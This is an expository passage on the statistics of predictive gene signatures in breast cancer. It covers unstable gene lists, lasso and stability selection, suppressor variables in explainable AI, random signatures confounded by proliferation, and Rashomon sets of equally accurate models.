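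Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany (2006), in *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list*, extended this reasoning from pairs of genes to whole lists. Their method, probably approximately correct sorting, estimates how much two lists will overlap for a given number of patients. It treats each measured correlation as a true value plus noise that shrinks as the sample grows. For breast cancer, they concluded that a typical overlap of 50% would require several thousand patients. Kim gives their estimates as 500 to 800 patients for an overlap of 20% and roughly 2,000 to 3,000 for 50%.

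Kim's results broadly agreed with this. The average overlap between gene lists rose from 1.33% with 100 patients to 16.56% with 600. But two random groups of 600 from a pool of 1,372 share about 262 patients, which makes their lists more alike. Groups with no shared patients would probably have needed to be larger to reach the same overlap.

A larger sample makes the ranking stable, but it doesn't make the top-ranked genes the only ones that predict well. With enough patients, laboratories that all ranked genes by correlation would arrive at nearly the same top 70 because they used the same rule. Another 70 genes might still predict as well, as Statnikov and Aliferis's results on large resimulated samples suggest.

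Ein-Dor and colleagues also suggested a biological reason for the instability. Breast cancer may consist of several subgroups, each with its own "master" genes that control whether the tumour spreads. Such a gene would correlate strongly with the outcome within its subgroup but weakly elsewhere, so its overall correlation would depend on how many members of that subgroup were in the sample. The gene might not rank near the top even in a very large mixed sample.

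Kim found some evidence that studying subgroups separately improves prediction. With 200 training patients and one of the three classification methods, the average error rate was 35.9% when all the patients had tumours with oestrogen receptors and 38.7% when the group was mixed. Kim did not test whether the gene lists also became more stable.

### Similar accuracy but different predictions

Lists with few genes in common can still lead to the same predictions. In a separate test, Kim set aside 100 patients, trained classifiers on different random groups of the others and compared their predictions for the 100. Two classifiers gave the same prediction for 83.3% of these patients when each was trained on 100 cases, 94.6% with 300 and 96.5% with 500. Predictions agreed closely at much smaller sample sizes than the gene lists did.

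The classifiers agreed with each other more often than they were right. Kim balanced the two outcome groups, so guessing would be wrong half the time, and the best average error rate was 34.7%. Classifiers that agree on more than 95% of patients but are wrong about a third of them must be making mostly the same mistakes. They also agreed partly because their training groups had many patients in common.

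Published signatures agree less often. In *A comprehensive analysis of prognostic signatures reveals the high predictive capacity*, Reyal, van Vliet and colleagues (2008) applied nine signatures to tumours from 1,127 patients. The signatures had similar average accuracy, but all nine gave the same prediction for only 44% of the 724 patients with data on metastasis and 49% of the 403 with data on death from breast cancer. Agreement was no better within subgroups defined by oestrogen receptor and lymph node status, so mixing these types of patient does not explain the disagreement.

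Laas, Mallon and colleagues (2016), in *Low Concordance between Gene Expression Signatures*, compared eight signatures on 769 of these patients, whose tumours had oestrogen receptors but not high levels of HER2, a protein that promotes growth. The signatures' AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.72, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Median agreement fell from 79.4% for two signatures to 48.5% for all eight.

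These figures differ partly because a single differing prediction prevents unanimity but leaves most pairs in agreement. If seven signatures predict a good outcome and one predicts a poor one, 21 of the 28 pairs still agree. All eight agreed on 48.5% of patients, compared with the roughly 1% expected if each had predicted a poor outcome for the same proportion of patients, but at random. However, two of the eight were shortened versions of others in the comparison, which made agreement more likely.

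Some disagreements between signatures come from different cutoffs between good and poor outcomes rather than from different genes. Among the patients with data on metastasis, one signature assigned 68% to the poor-outcome group and another assigned 35%, so the two must disagree on at least 33% of these patients even if they rank them in the same order. The signatures also came from laboratories with different aims and methods, whereas each of Kim's comparisons used a single method and varied only the training patients. This may explain why Kim found so much more agreement.

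Laas and colleagues' counts show how the number of poor predictions relates to patients' outcomes. An event is a distant metastasis or death from breast cancer.

| Signatures predicting a poor outcome | Patients | Patients with an event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 198 | 13 (7%) |
| 1 of 8 | 138 | 22 (16%) |
| 2 to 6 of 8 | 198 | 44 (22%) |
| 7 of 8 | 60 | 20 (33%) |
| 8 of 8 | 175 | 62 (35%) |

The signatures carry information about risk, since patients had more events when more signatures predicted a poor outcome. A unanimous prediction of a good outcome was fairly reliable, but 65% of the patients for whom all eight signatures predicted a poor outcome had no recorded event. Reyal and colleagues saw the same pattern. When all nine of their signatures predicted a good outcome, the prediction was correct for 87% of patients in the metastasis data, compared with 45% when all nine predicted a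 poor one.

Kim considers the lack of shared genes a minor concern if the predictions agree, while Laas and colleagues regard the disagreement between predictions as an obstacle to routine clinical use. Both positions are reasonable, because patients deciding whether to have chemotherapy need consistent predictions rather than matching gene lists. For about half of the patients in these comparisons, that decision could depend on which signature the doctor chose.

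### Different genes from the same pathways

Many genes work together in pathways, groups of molecules that carry out a process such as cell division. Two signatures could therefore contain different genes but measure the same process. For example, one signature might include the gene for cyclin E1 and another the gene for cyclin E2, a closely related protein that also helps control cell division.

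*Pathway analysis reveals functional convergence of gene expression profiles in breast cancer* (Shen, Chinnaiyan and Ghosh, 2008) looked for such overlaps using 661 groups of related genes from earlier cancer studies. A group counted as enriched in a signature if the signature contained more of the group's genes than expected by chance. The 70-gene signature and a 512-gene signature based on wound healing shared only two genes but 142 enriched groups. A comparison of four signatures found 18 groups enriched in all of them, and the probability of finding so many by chance was 0.0002. Several of these groups involve the response to oestrogen.

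The threshold for enrichment was lenient. A group counted as enriched if its p-value was below 0.3, which can happen by chance up to 30% of the time. If enrichment occurred at that rate, independently in each signature, about 661 × 0.3² = 59 groups would appear in both members of a pair, and about five would appear in all four signatures. The observed numbers are well above this, which is good evidence that the signatures are related. But any individual group could easily be on the list by chance, and in nine of the 18 shared groups the 70-gene signature contributed just one gene, so the evidence about any particular pathway is weak.

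Reyal and colleagues tested more directly whether signatures contained different members of the same correlated groups. They expanded seven of their signatures by adding every gene whose correlation with a gene already in the signature was above 0.7 or below −0.7. Before this expansion, no microarray probe (a spot or set of spots that measures one gene) appeared in more than four signatures. Afterwards, 72 probes appeared in at least five, and many of these measured genes involved in DNA copying and cell division. Some increase in overlap was inevitable because the expanded signatures were about three times as long. But the genes they shared fit the idea that many signatures partly measure how fast a tumour is growing.

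Huang, Murphy and Xu (2018) found a similar pattern in a larger comparison, *Genes and functions from breast cancer signatures*. The 33 signatures they collected contained 1,895 different genes, of which only 238 (13%) appeared in more than one signature. Of the 1,979 biological functions associated with the signatures, 429 (22%) appeared more than once, and most of these were connected with cell division. The most common gene, MKI67, is a marker of dividing cells and appeared in eight signatures. Functions overlap only modestly more than genes do, and the functional categories are often broad enough to include quite different lists of genes.

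Abraham and colleagues used groups of genes to make prediction more stable. They took 5,414 predefined gene sets and used the average activity of each set as a feature in place of the individual genes. Averaging reduces noise. If each of s genes has noise with variance σ², and the noise in any two genes has correlation ρ, the variance of the noise in their average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/s).

With 30 genes and independent noise, the variance falls to one-thirtieth of its original value. If ρ is 0.2, it falls only to about 23%, because averaging cannot remove the noise that the genes share.

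They trained classifiers on each of five datasets and tested them on the other four. The gene sets predicted about as well as individual genes, with an AUC of about 0.7 at best. The rankings of gene sets were more consistent than those of individual genes, both when the researchers resampled patients within a dataset and when they compared datasets. But some redundancy remained. The two top-ranked sets consisted of genes whose activity follows that of MKI67 and CCNA2, which are both involved in cell division, so one set could probably stand in for the other.

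### How selection methods handle correlated genes

Van 't Veer's method scores each gene separately, so it can select many genes that carry much the same information. Many newer methods avoid some of this repetition by choosing genes jointly, but correlated genes can make their choices unstable in other ways.

The lasso, one of the most widely used, predicts the outcome as a weighted sum of the features. It chooses the weights b₁, b₂ and so on to minimise

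½ × (average squared error) + λ × (|b₁| + |b₂| + …).

The second term is a penalty on large weights, and λ sets its strength. The penalty makes many weights exactly zero, which removes those features from the list. If two features are identical, only the sum of their weights affects the predictions. Splitting that sum differently doesn't change the penalty either, as long as neither weight is negative. The lasso then has infinitely many equally good solutions, and the software returns one of them.

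If the features are similar but not identical, the lasso often keeps only one. Suppose two genes have correlations of 0.40 and 0.35 with the outcome and 0.9 with each other, all variables have a standard deviation of 1, and λ is 0.1. The lasso gives the first gene a weight of 0.30 and the second a weight of zero. If small chance differences in another sample swapped the two genes' correlations with the outcome, the lasso would keep the second gene and drop the first.

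The elastic net adds a penalty on the squares of the weights,

½ × μ × (b₁² + b₂² + …),

where μ sets its strength. This penalty favours sharing weight between similar features. Giving a total weight of 1 to one feature makes the sum of squares 1, whereas giving 0.5 to each of two features makes it 0.5. Identical features therefore receive equal weights. In the example with the two genes, adding this penalty with μ = 0.5 changes the weights to about 0.16 and 0.07. If the two correlations with the outcome traded places, the weights would too, but both genes would stay on the list. The list is more stable but also longer, and it includes genes that a minimal sufficient set would leave out.

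Stability selection builds resampling into the method. It repeatedly draws a random half of the patients, runs a selection method such as the lasso on each half, and keeps only the features that appear in a large share of the runs, typically 60% to 90%. Under certain assumptions, including that the method treats all irrelevant features alike, the expected number of irrelevant features in the final list is at most

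q² / ((2π − 1) × p),

where q is the average number of features selected in each run, π is the required share of runs and p is the total number of features. With 5,852 genes, 70 selections per run and a required share of 90%, the limit is about one irrelevant gene.

Stability selection can also miss important genes when they are correlated. If five genes are interchangeable and each run selects one of them at random, each gene appears in about 20% of the runs. None reaches the threshold, so the final list contains none of the five, even though every run selected one. Counting how often a run selects any member of a correlated group avoids this problem, but the researcher must first decide which genes belong together.

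A stability index summarises how similar the selected lists are. Kuncheva's index compares two lists of k features chosen from p. If the lists share o features, the index is

(o − k²/p) / (k − k²/p).

The term k²/p is the overlap expected by chance, so the index averages 0 for lists picked at random and is 1 for identical lists. For the top-70 lists of Ein-Dor and colleagues, the index is 0.48 when the groups share most of their patients and 0.16 under bootstrapping. The index requires both lists to have the same length. In *Algebraic Comparison*, Jurman, Riccadonna and colleagues (2012) developed a permutation-based method that can also compare lists of different lengths, and applied it to prostate-cancer data from two countries.

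An index that counts only exact matches can be misleading when features are redundant. In the earlier example with 10 groups of five interchangeable features, two lists that each take one feature from every group share two features on average. Random lists of the same length would also share k²/p = 10²/50 = 2, so the average index is 0 even though every list contains all the available information. A low index shows that the features on the lists change, but we have to compare predictions or correlated groups to find out whether the information changes too.

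### The 70-gene signature in the clinic

The 70-gene signature is now a commercial test called MammaPrint. Its manufacturer has fixed the list, so every patient's result depends on the same genes, and the instability of gene selection does not make the test unstable. For patients, the important questions are whether this list predicts well in new groups and whether using it leads to better treatment.

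The signature has predicted outcomes in new patients, though less strongly than in the first studies. CancerNetwork reported a validation study in which patients with a high-risk signature developed distant metastases at 1.8 times the rate of low-risk patients and died at 2.5 times the rate. The signature classified 63% of 291 patients as high-risk, compared with 85% for Adjuvant! Online, a program that estimates risk from clinical information such as tumour size. The test could therefore spare some patients chemotherapy if its low-risk results are reliable.

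Laas and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the test for classifying women under 61 as having a high or low risk of recurrence. MINDACT, a randomised trial with more than 6,000 patients, then examined whether doctors could use it to decide on chemotherapy. The first results appeared in August 2016. Among women with a high clinical risk but a low-risk signature who did not receive chemotherapy, 94.7% were alive without distant metastases after five years. Longer follow-up, published in 2021, suggested that chemotherapy still helped women aged 50 or younger in this group, but made little difference for older women. The trial supports using this signature for some patients, but it does not show that these 70 genes are better than the alternatives, because it did not include classifiers built from other sets of genes.

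## Why a predictive set need not contain causes

A gene signature can predict well in new patients even if none of its genes affects the disease. This may not matter for choosing a treatment, but many researchers also treat signatures as lists of candidate causes, because genes that drive a cancer are possible drug targets. A feature that is not a cause can still improve prediction if it shares a cause with the outcome, is an effect of the outcome, or cancels noise in another feature.

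### Common causes, effects and suppressors

Barometers predict storms because of a common cause, or confounder:

barometer ← air pressure → storm

The barometer helps only if the classifier lacks an accurate measurement of the pressure itself. Confounders are often missing from the data, and the features they influence then substitute for them.

For an effect of the outcome, the diagram is simpler:

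disease → symptom

An outcome's effects can predict it better than its causes can. A cause may produce a disease in only a few of the people exposed to it, while a symptom may appear in almost everyone who is ill and hardly anyone else. But some effects come too late to be useful. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) mention in *Feature salience* that models have relied on chest tubes instead of signs of disease. Doctors insert these tubes to treat conditions such as a collapsed lung, so a tube in an X-ray is good evidence of the condition but doesn't help diagnose an untreated patient.

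A suppressor is unrelated to the outcome but influences a feature that the outcome also influences:

outcome → x1 ← suppressor

Let y be the outcome and d a disturbance independent of y. The classifier receives x1 = y + d and x2 = d, so it can recover y exactly by calculating x1 − x2. If y and d are fair coin tosses, there are four equally likely cases.

| y | d | x1 = y + d | x2 = d | x1 − x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
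| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A classifier that uses only x2 is right half the time. One that uses only x1 is right 75% of the time, because y can take either value when x1 = 1. A classifier that uses both is always right. Any perfectly accurate model must therefore use x2, although x2 alone gives no information about y.

The pair {x1, x2} is also the only minimal sufficient set, so even a unique Markov boundary may contain no causes of the outcome. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) points out that the suppressor, x2, becomes informative about y once x1 is known. It therefore belongs to the boundary for the same reason as the earthquake in the burglar-alarm example.

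Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a noisier example. The outcome is +1 or −1, x1 is the outcome plus random noise, and x2 is pure noise that correlates with the noise in x1. If the correlation is c and the two noises have standard deviations s1 and s2, the best linear classifier uses the sign of

x1 − (c × s1/s2) × x2.

Subtracting x2 in this way reduces the noise variance from s1² to s1²(1 − c²). With s1² = 0.8, s2² = 0.5 and c = 0.8, accuracy rises from 87% to 97%. The classifier calculates x1 − 1.01·x2, so x2, which is unrelated to the outcome, gets slightly more weight than x1, which carries all the information.

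Haufe and colleagues also describe a medical case in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, the same reading may be a warning sign in a young patient and unremarkable in an old one. A good model would use age to adjust the reading, even though age alone would not help predict the disease.

Clark and colleagues note that a model that relies on a confounded feature can fail when that feature's association with the outcome changes, for example in another hospital, whereas suppressors often improve performance. But a suppressor, too, helps only while it remains correlated with the noise in the other feature.

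### Should a suppressor count as important?

If a feature is important when the model uses it, then x2 is important. When x1 is 1, changing x2 from 0 to 1 changes the output from 1 to 0. Both combinations occur in the data, so this conclusion holds whether or not the test allows impossible inputs.

Haufe and colleagues argue that such a feature should not count as important. They want attribution methods to have the "statistical association property", meaning that a method assigns importance to a feature only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. Many popular methods lack this property. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) also favors this criterion over one based on influence on the model's decision. One advantage of the criterion is that it depends only on the data, so researchers can construct artificial datasets in which they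 know the important features.

The main reasons for the criterion are practical. A doctor might reject a good model because an attribution method highlights something irrelevant to the disease. A biologist might mistake a suppressor for part of the disease mechanism. If a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex, an importance score alone does not show whether the model favours one sex or corrects another measurement for a sex difference unrelated to job performance.

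Haufe and colleagues also question whether a model like x1 − x2 "uses" x2 at all, since its output is statistically independent of x2. The answer depends on what one changes. Changing the disturbance d shifts x1 and x2 equally and leaves the output the same, but changing only the x2 value given to the model does change the output. An engineer deciding whether to disconnect the sensor for x2 needs to know the effect of changing x2 alone, and Haufe and colleagues accept that developers may want to know which inputs they can remove.

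The association criterion also excludes features that matter only jointly. In the earlier example where the outcome is 1 when two coin tosses differ, a method with the property must give both tosses zero importance, because neither is associated with the outcome on its own. This conflicts with one hope that Haufe and colleagues mention, that attribution methods will reveal complex interactions between genes.

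No statistical criterion alone can solve this problem. The same data would arise if x2 and y were the independent tosses and x1 were 1 exactly when they differed. In that case, x2 would be a disturbance that scrambles x1, not a cause of the outcome as in the original example. Only knowledge of how the data arose can distinguish the two cases, which supports Haufe and colleagues' broader argument that interpreting a model requires knowing the causal structure behind its training data.

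### Random gene sets that predict survival

Cancer researchers often argue that a biological mechanism matters in patients because a gene signature of that mechanism predicts survival. Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, tested this argument with signatures that should have nothing to do with cancer. They used the same 295 patients in whom van de Vijver and colleagues had tested the 70-gene signature. For each set of genes, they:

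1. calculated the first principal component, the weighted combination of the genes' activity that varies most between patients;
2. divided the patients into two halves at the median of this score;
3. tested whether the two halves differed in survival.

Three signatures were significantly associated with survival. The first came from a study of how laughter after a meal affects blood cells, the second came from the brains of mice that had suffered social defeat, and the third distinguished skin fibroblasts (connective-tissue cells) from different parts of the body.

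Venet and colleagues then tested 1,890 gene sets from a database that covers all of biomedicine. Of these, 67% were associated with survival at p < 0.05, a threshold that only 5% should pass if there were no real associations. When they replaced each set with randomly chosen genes, 77% passed. More than 90% of random sets with over 100 genes passed. For the two largest sizes tested, 714 and 1,345 genes, all 1,000 random sets passed.

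The main analysis compared each of 47 published breast-cancer signatures with 1,000 random gene sets of the same size. Forty-two of the signatures were associated with survival. But 11 did worse than the median random set, and 28 were not significantly better than random, meaning that they did not outperform 95% of the random sets. (The abstract gives 28, but the results section counts 18 that passed, which would leave 29.) An association with survival is therefore weak evidence for a mechanism, because most sets of genes would show one.

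Venet and colleagues suspected that the confounder was proliferation, the rate at which cells divide:

activity of many genes ← proliferation → survival

To measure it, they began with PCNA, a protein that encircles DNA and helps to copy it. In data from 36 healthy tissues, they selected the 131 genes (the top 1%) whose activity rose and fell most closely with PCNA's. The median activity of these genes in a tumour is its "meta-PCNA" index. They chose the genes without using data from cancer patients, so the index's predictive power could not have come from fitting it to patients' survival.

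The next step was to remove proliferation from the data. For each gene, Venet and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicted its activity from the index, and then calculated

adjusted activity = average activity + (measured activity − predicted activity).

Adjusting for the index sharply weakened the published signatures' association with survival, although a few remained strong predictors. The associations persisted when the adjustment was repeated with index values shuffled among the patients, which suggests that the adjustment had not simply damaged the data. Before adjustment, the signatures that correlated most closely with the index also had the strongest associations with survival (R² = 0.9).

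Other data also point to proliferation. *Meta-analysis of gene expression profiles in breast cancer* found 524 genes individually associated with survival, and 71% of them were strongly co-expressed with proliferation genes.

### Why deleting cell-cycle genes did not help

Earlier researchers had tried to rule out proliferation by deleting known cell-cycle genes from their signatures. Venet and colleagues tested this on a signature of embryonic stem cells, removing every gene on any of three lists of cell-cycle genes. This removed the genes most strongly correlated with the meta-PCNA index, but the rest were still far more correlated with it than genes in general.

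The problem is that proliferation affects far more genes than these lists contain. In the 295 tumours, 58% of all genes on the chip were significantly correlated with the index. Many of the correlations may be weak, but a signature combines many genes. Suppose each gene in a set of s genes has a correlation of r with proliferation and the rest of its variation is independent. The correlation between proliferation and the genes' average is then

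r / √(r² + (1 − r²)/s).

If each gene has a correlation of only 0.3 with proliferation and the genes are otherwise independent, the average of 100 genes has a correlation of 0.95 with it. This explains why large random sets of genes predicted survival so reliably.

Manjang, Tripathi and colleagues (2021), in *Prognostic gene expression signatures of breast cancer*, deleted genes much more extensively. For each of 48 signatures, they removed its genes and all genes involved in the same biological processes, then drew random sets from the remaining genes. For 43 of the signatures, more than 5% of the random sets still predicted the outcome, even after a strict correction for multiple tests. Removing 664 proliferation genes as well did not change the main result, and a second, larger dataset gave similar results.

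The substitutes show that predictive success cannot establish a mechanism, but a signature made of real causes could have equally good substitutes. In the earlier three-gene example, gene B could replace gene A in the classifier even though A was a cause of the disease. Manjang and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that none of the signatures has a sensible biological interpretation.

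### Objections to the random-signature study

One of the objections Liu, Egan and Zacksenhaus (2013) raised in *A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* was that the associations were weak. The three unrelated signatures had hazard ratios of 2.4, 1.9 and 1.8, where a ratio of 2 means that patients in one group die at twice the rate of those in the other. Liu and colleagues suggested that a valid signature should exceed 4. But the median for the published signatures was only 3.8 in the same patients, and below 2.5 in the other analyses by Venet and colleagues, so a threshold of 4 would exclude most of them too.

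Liu and colleagues also objected that the test counted associations in either direction, whereas a biological theory usually predicts that high activity of certain genes is bad for the patient. They estimated that requiring the right direction would halve the number of chance successes. If so, the share of random sets that reached significance would fall from 77% to about 38%. But the share expected without any real association would also fall, from 5% to 2.5%, so random sets would still succeed about 15 times as often as expected.

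Venet and colleagues tested the three unrelated signatures on only one group of patients, but they repeated the larger comparisons with recurrence as the outcome and in a second cohort.

| | First cohort, survival | First cohort, recurrence | Second cohort, survival | Second cohort, recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 295 | 295 | 380 | 393 |
| Patients with an event | 79 | 101 | 96 | 139 |
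| Database gene sets with p < 0.05 | 67% | 56% | 52% | 45% |
| Published signatures that beat the best 5% of random sets | 40% | 35% | 29% | 31% |

Results from the first cohort overestimated how often gene sets predict the outcome, but the published signatures did no better relative to random sets in the second cohort.

Liu and colleagues retested the social-defeat signature in other patients, all with HER2-positive tumours, and obtained hazard ratios of about 0.8, 1.2 and 1.1. These are close to 1, which would mean no effect. However, *GOBO*, which describes an online tool for testing breast-cancer signatures, reports that proliferation-related signatures predict outcome mainly in tumours with oestrogen receptors. The retest shows that the effect is not equally strong in every type of breast cancer, but it doesn't refute the result for mixed groups of patients.

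Liu and colleagues also compared their own 17-gene signature with 1,000 random sets. It ranked 2nd, 12th and 2nd in three analyses, so it passed the test Venet and colleagues had proposed. Four of the eight genes that are more active in high-risk tumours are cell-cycle genes, so the signature's performance may still partly reflect proliferation.

Manjang and colleagues criticised the original study for not correcting for multiple tests. With their correction, the median random signature was significant for only 19 of 48 signature sizes, down from 37. The claim that "most" random signatures predict survival therefore depends on the statistical threshold and the size of the signature. But the correction multiplies all p-values by the same number, so it does not change how a published signature ranks among random ones.

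Saberi Ansar, Eslahchii and colleagues (2019), in *Significant random signatures reveals new biomarker for breast cancer*, defended the published signatures with a different test. They shuffled the outcomes among the patients 1,000 times and found that 40 of 48 signatures did better with the real outcomes than with the shuffled ones. But a random gene set that tracks proliferation would pass this test too, because the test only checks whether a signature is associated with outcome. The dispute is about whether that association is stronger than that of other genes.

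In *Significance Analysis of Prognostic Signatures*, Beck, Knoblauch and colleagues (2013) responded by building the comparison with random sets into a new method. To pass, a gene set must separate patients with different outcomes, do so better than random sets, and contain unusually many individually predictive genes. Of 5,320 gene sets tested on breast-cancer data, 28% met the first requirement but only 11% met all three. The method filters out many uninformative sets, but a set can still beat random genes because it measures the confounder better, and the top ten included a set for cell division.

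### Tumour subtype as another confounder

Proliferation may not fully explain why random gene sets predict survival. Shimoni (2018), in *Association between expression of random gene sets and survival is evident*, tested random sets of 64 genes in 34 datasets from many types of cancer. In 17 of the datasets, significantly more than 5% of the sets predicted survival. Adjusting for the meta-PCNA index, a measure of proliferation, removed the excess in only two of those 17. In breast cancer, the adjustment reduced the share of predictive sets from 21% to 14%.

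Shimoni proposed that tumour subtypes were often responsible. If a dataset mixes two subtypes that differ in both survival and the activity of thousands of genes, almost any large set of genes can tell them apart:

activity of many genes ← tumour subtype → survival

When Shimoni combined two kinds of brain tumour with very different survival, 99% of random sets were predictive. Within the five standard subtypes of breast cancer, the share was between 3.6% and 7.4%, close to the expected 5%. Some of this drop came from having fewer patients in each group. Shimoni also took all the cancers with an unusual share of predictive random sets and divided the patients into clusters of similar tumours. The share returned to normal in 65 of 106 clusters, compared with 32 of 106 random groups of the same sizes.

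In breast cancer, subtype and proliferation overlap as explanations because some subtypes grow faster than others. An analyst who adjusts for one therefore also removes part of the other.

### What would show that a gene is a cause

Adjusting for a suspected confounder cannot settle whether a gene is a cause. Suppose a gene makes tumour cells divide faster, and this shortens survival:

gene → proliferation → survival

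Adjusting for proliferation would remove a gene's association with survival whether the gene drives proliferation or merely responds to it. Venet and colleagues therefore stress that they did not show that proliferation drives breast cancer.

More direct evidence comes from perturbation experiments, in which researchers change the gene and observe what happens. The gene MELK shows why they are needed. High MELK activity is associated with aggressive disease, which made the gene look like a promising drug target (Giuliano, Lin and colleagues, 2018, *MELK expression correlates with tumor mitotic activity*). More than a dozen publications had also reported that cancer cells grew more slowly when MELK was blocked with either drugs or RNA interference, which reduces a gene's activity without altering its DNA.

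*CRISPR/Cas9 mutagenesis invalidates a putative cancer dependency targeted in on-going clinical trials* describes a more precise test, which used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to disable the MELK gene in two breast-cancer cell lines and one melanoma line. The breast-cancer cells without a working copy of the gene grew at the normal rate. Giuliano and colleagues then disabled MELK in more cells from several cancer types, and these also grew normally in culture, under stress, during chemotherapy and in living animals. MELK activity seems to have predicted aggressive disease because dividing cells produce more MELK.

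The drug results had misled researchers because the drugs also affected other targets. *The role of MELK in cancer* notes that one MELK inhibitor still slowed the growth of cells without MELK. But it also reports that in some breast-cancer models, removing MELK strongly reduced growth when the cells were sparse, though it had little effect in crowded cultures. A single negative experiment therefore shows only that the gene is unnecessary under the conditions tested.

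A convincing case that a gene is causal would show that different ways of disabling it have the same effect, that restoring it reverses the effect, and that the result holds in conditions that resemble a real tumour. Even then, an effect on cell growth in a dish might not carry over to patients' survival. The strongest evidence that changing the gene's activity helps patients would be a randomised trial of a drug that acts specifically on that gene.

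Causes may also be poor predictors. In *Genome-wide identification and analysis of prognostic features in human cancers*, Smith and Sheltzer (2022) analysed data from 10,884 patients and found more than 100,000 features that predicted outcome. Genes known to drive cancer and the targets of successful cancer drugs were rarely among them. The strongest predictors of poor survival were widely active cell-cycle and housekeeping genes, and Smith and Sheltzer report that nearly all therapies aimed at such features had failed in clinical trials. One possible reason is that a cause must vary between patients to predict who will do worse. If every tumour in a study depended equally on the same gene, that gene could be an excellent drug target and still have no predictive value.

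## Equally accurate models that rely on different inputs

When several sets of features carry the same information, a training procedure can build an accurate model from any of them, and the set it uses may change from one run to the next. Two models can therefore be equally accurate on the same patients but respond to different measurements. Their attributions will then differ, which may look like a fault in the attribution method.

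### The Rashomon set

Different models can be about equally accurate, which the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) called the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four people give different accounts of the same incident. Suppose a researcher wants the best linear equation that uses five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 possible choices, and many of them usually have errors within 1% of the lowest. Breiman gave three such equations as an example, and only one of their 14 variables appeared in more than one equation. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data, starting from different random weights, and the runs ended in 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

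Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, gave a formal definition. Let F be a class of models, L(f, Z) the loss (the penalty for errors) of model f on a case Z, and f_ref a reference model, such as one that a hospital already uses. For a tolerance ε, the Rashomon set is

R(ε) = {f in F : E[L(f, Z)] ≤ E[L(f_ref, Z)] + ε},

where E is the average over the population. The set contains every model in the class whose average loss exceeds that of the reference model by at most ε. The five barometer models are all perfectly accurate, so they belong to the same Rashomon set even if ε is zero.

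For linear models, according to Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, the set is an ellipsoid around the best-fitting weights. Correlation between features stretches this ellipsoid. Suppose two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of ρ, and the best model gives each a weight of 0.5. Moving an amount d of weight from one feature to the other raises the average squared error by

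2(1 − ρ)d².

If ρ is 0.98, moving all the weight to one feature (d = 0.5) adds only 0.01 to the error. Raising both weights by 0.5 would add 2(1 + ρ)d² = 0.99, 99 times as much. The data therefore determine the sum of the weights quite precisely but constrain the difference between them only weakly.

Computing the whole Rashomon set of a neural network is not feasible. Researchers usually approximate it by training many networks from different random starting weights and discarding those that perform too badly (Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato, 2026, *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning*). This approximation includes only models that the chosen training procedure reaches.

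### How training selects one of the models

Heilmann and colleagues list many decisions that determine which model a developer ends up with, including how to prepare the data, which type of model to train, when to stop training and which random seed to use. The seed is a number that fixes all the random choices a program makes.

A linear model with two identical features shows how the seed can matter. Suppose the predictions are best whenever the two weights add up to 1. Gradient descent repeatedly changes each weight a little to reduce the error. Because the two features always have the same value, each step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. If the weights start at 0.3 and −0.1, they end at 0.7 and 0.3. Swapping the starting values swaps the final ones. When the features are very similar but not identical, the weights do move closer together,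 but slowly, and training may stop long before they are equal.

Data order matters because networks usually learn from small batches of cases, and each batch changes the weights that the next one starts from. The type of model, or architecture, also affects how much a model relies on each of several correlated features. Gradient boosting builds decision trees in series, training each one to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. If the first tree uses one of two correlated features, it removes much of the error that the other could have corrected. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) describes how this can concentrate the attribution on an arbitrary feature. A random forest trains its trees independently, so different trees can use different features and the attribution tends to be more even.

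### Comparing attributions after retraining

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, tested three sources of randomness, separately and together: the initial weights, the order of the data and dropout, which switches off random units of the network during training. They used three tabular datasets (spoken letters, handwritten digits and waveforms) and two image datasets (clothing in Fashion-MNIST and colour images of objects in CIFAR-10). The tabular networks had two hidden layers, and the image networks were ResNet-20s, a standard type. For each dataset and each of four batch sizes, they trained 100 models varying only the initial weights, 100 varying only the data order, 100 varying only dropout and 100 varying all three, for a total of 8,000 models.

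Models with nearly the same accuracy often made different predictions on individual cases. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy stayed between 85.7% and 86.8% in every condition, but at least two models in the Rashomon set predicted different classes for up to about half of the test images. On Fashion-MNIST, the share was typically below 20%. An image counts toward this share even if only one model out of 100 predicts a different class from the rest.

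To compare attributions, Apicella and colleagues looked only at pairs of models that predicted the same class for the same input. They took the k features with the highest scores in each model and calculated the overlap:

number of features in both lists / k.

They repeated this with k set to 5%, 10%, 20% and 25% of the features, and with four attribution methods. Overlap was generally lowest when the initial weights varied, alone or with the other sources, and higher when only data order or dropout varied. This pattern was clear on the tabular data but weaker on the images. On the tabular data, varying the initial weights usually produced the fewest near-optimal models but the least similar attributions, so a larger Rashomon set did not mean more disagreement.

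The difference between tabular and image data is hard to interpret because the models for each had different architectures. Apicella and colleagues suggest that chance agreement may be more likely on CIFAR-10, where the top 10% contains about 307 values. But two random selections of 10% share 10% of their members on average, however many features there are, so having more features would not raise the average overlap.

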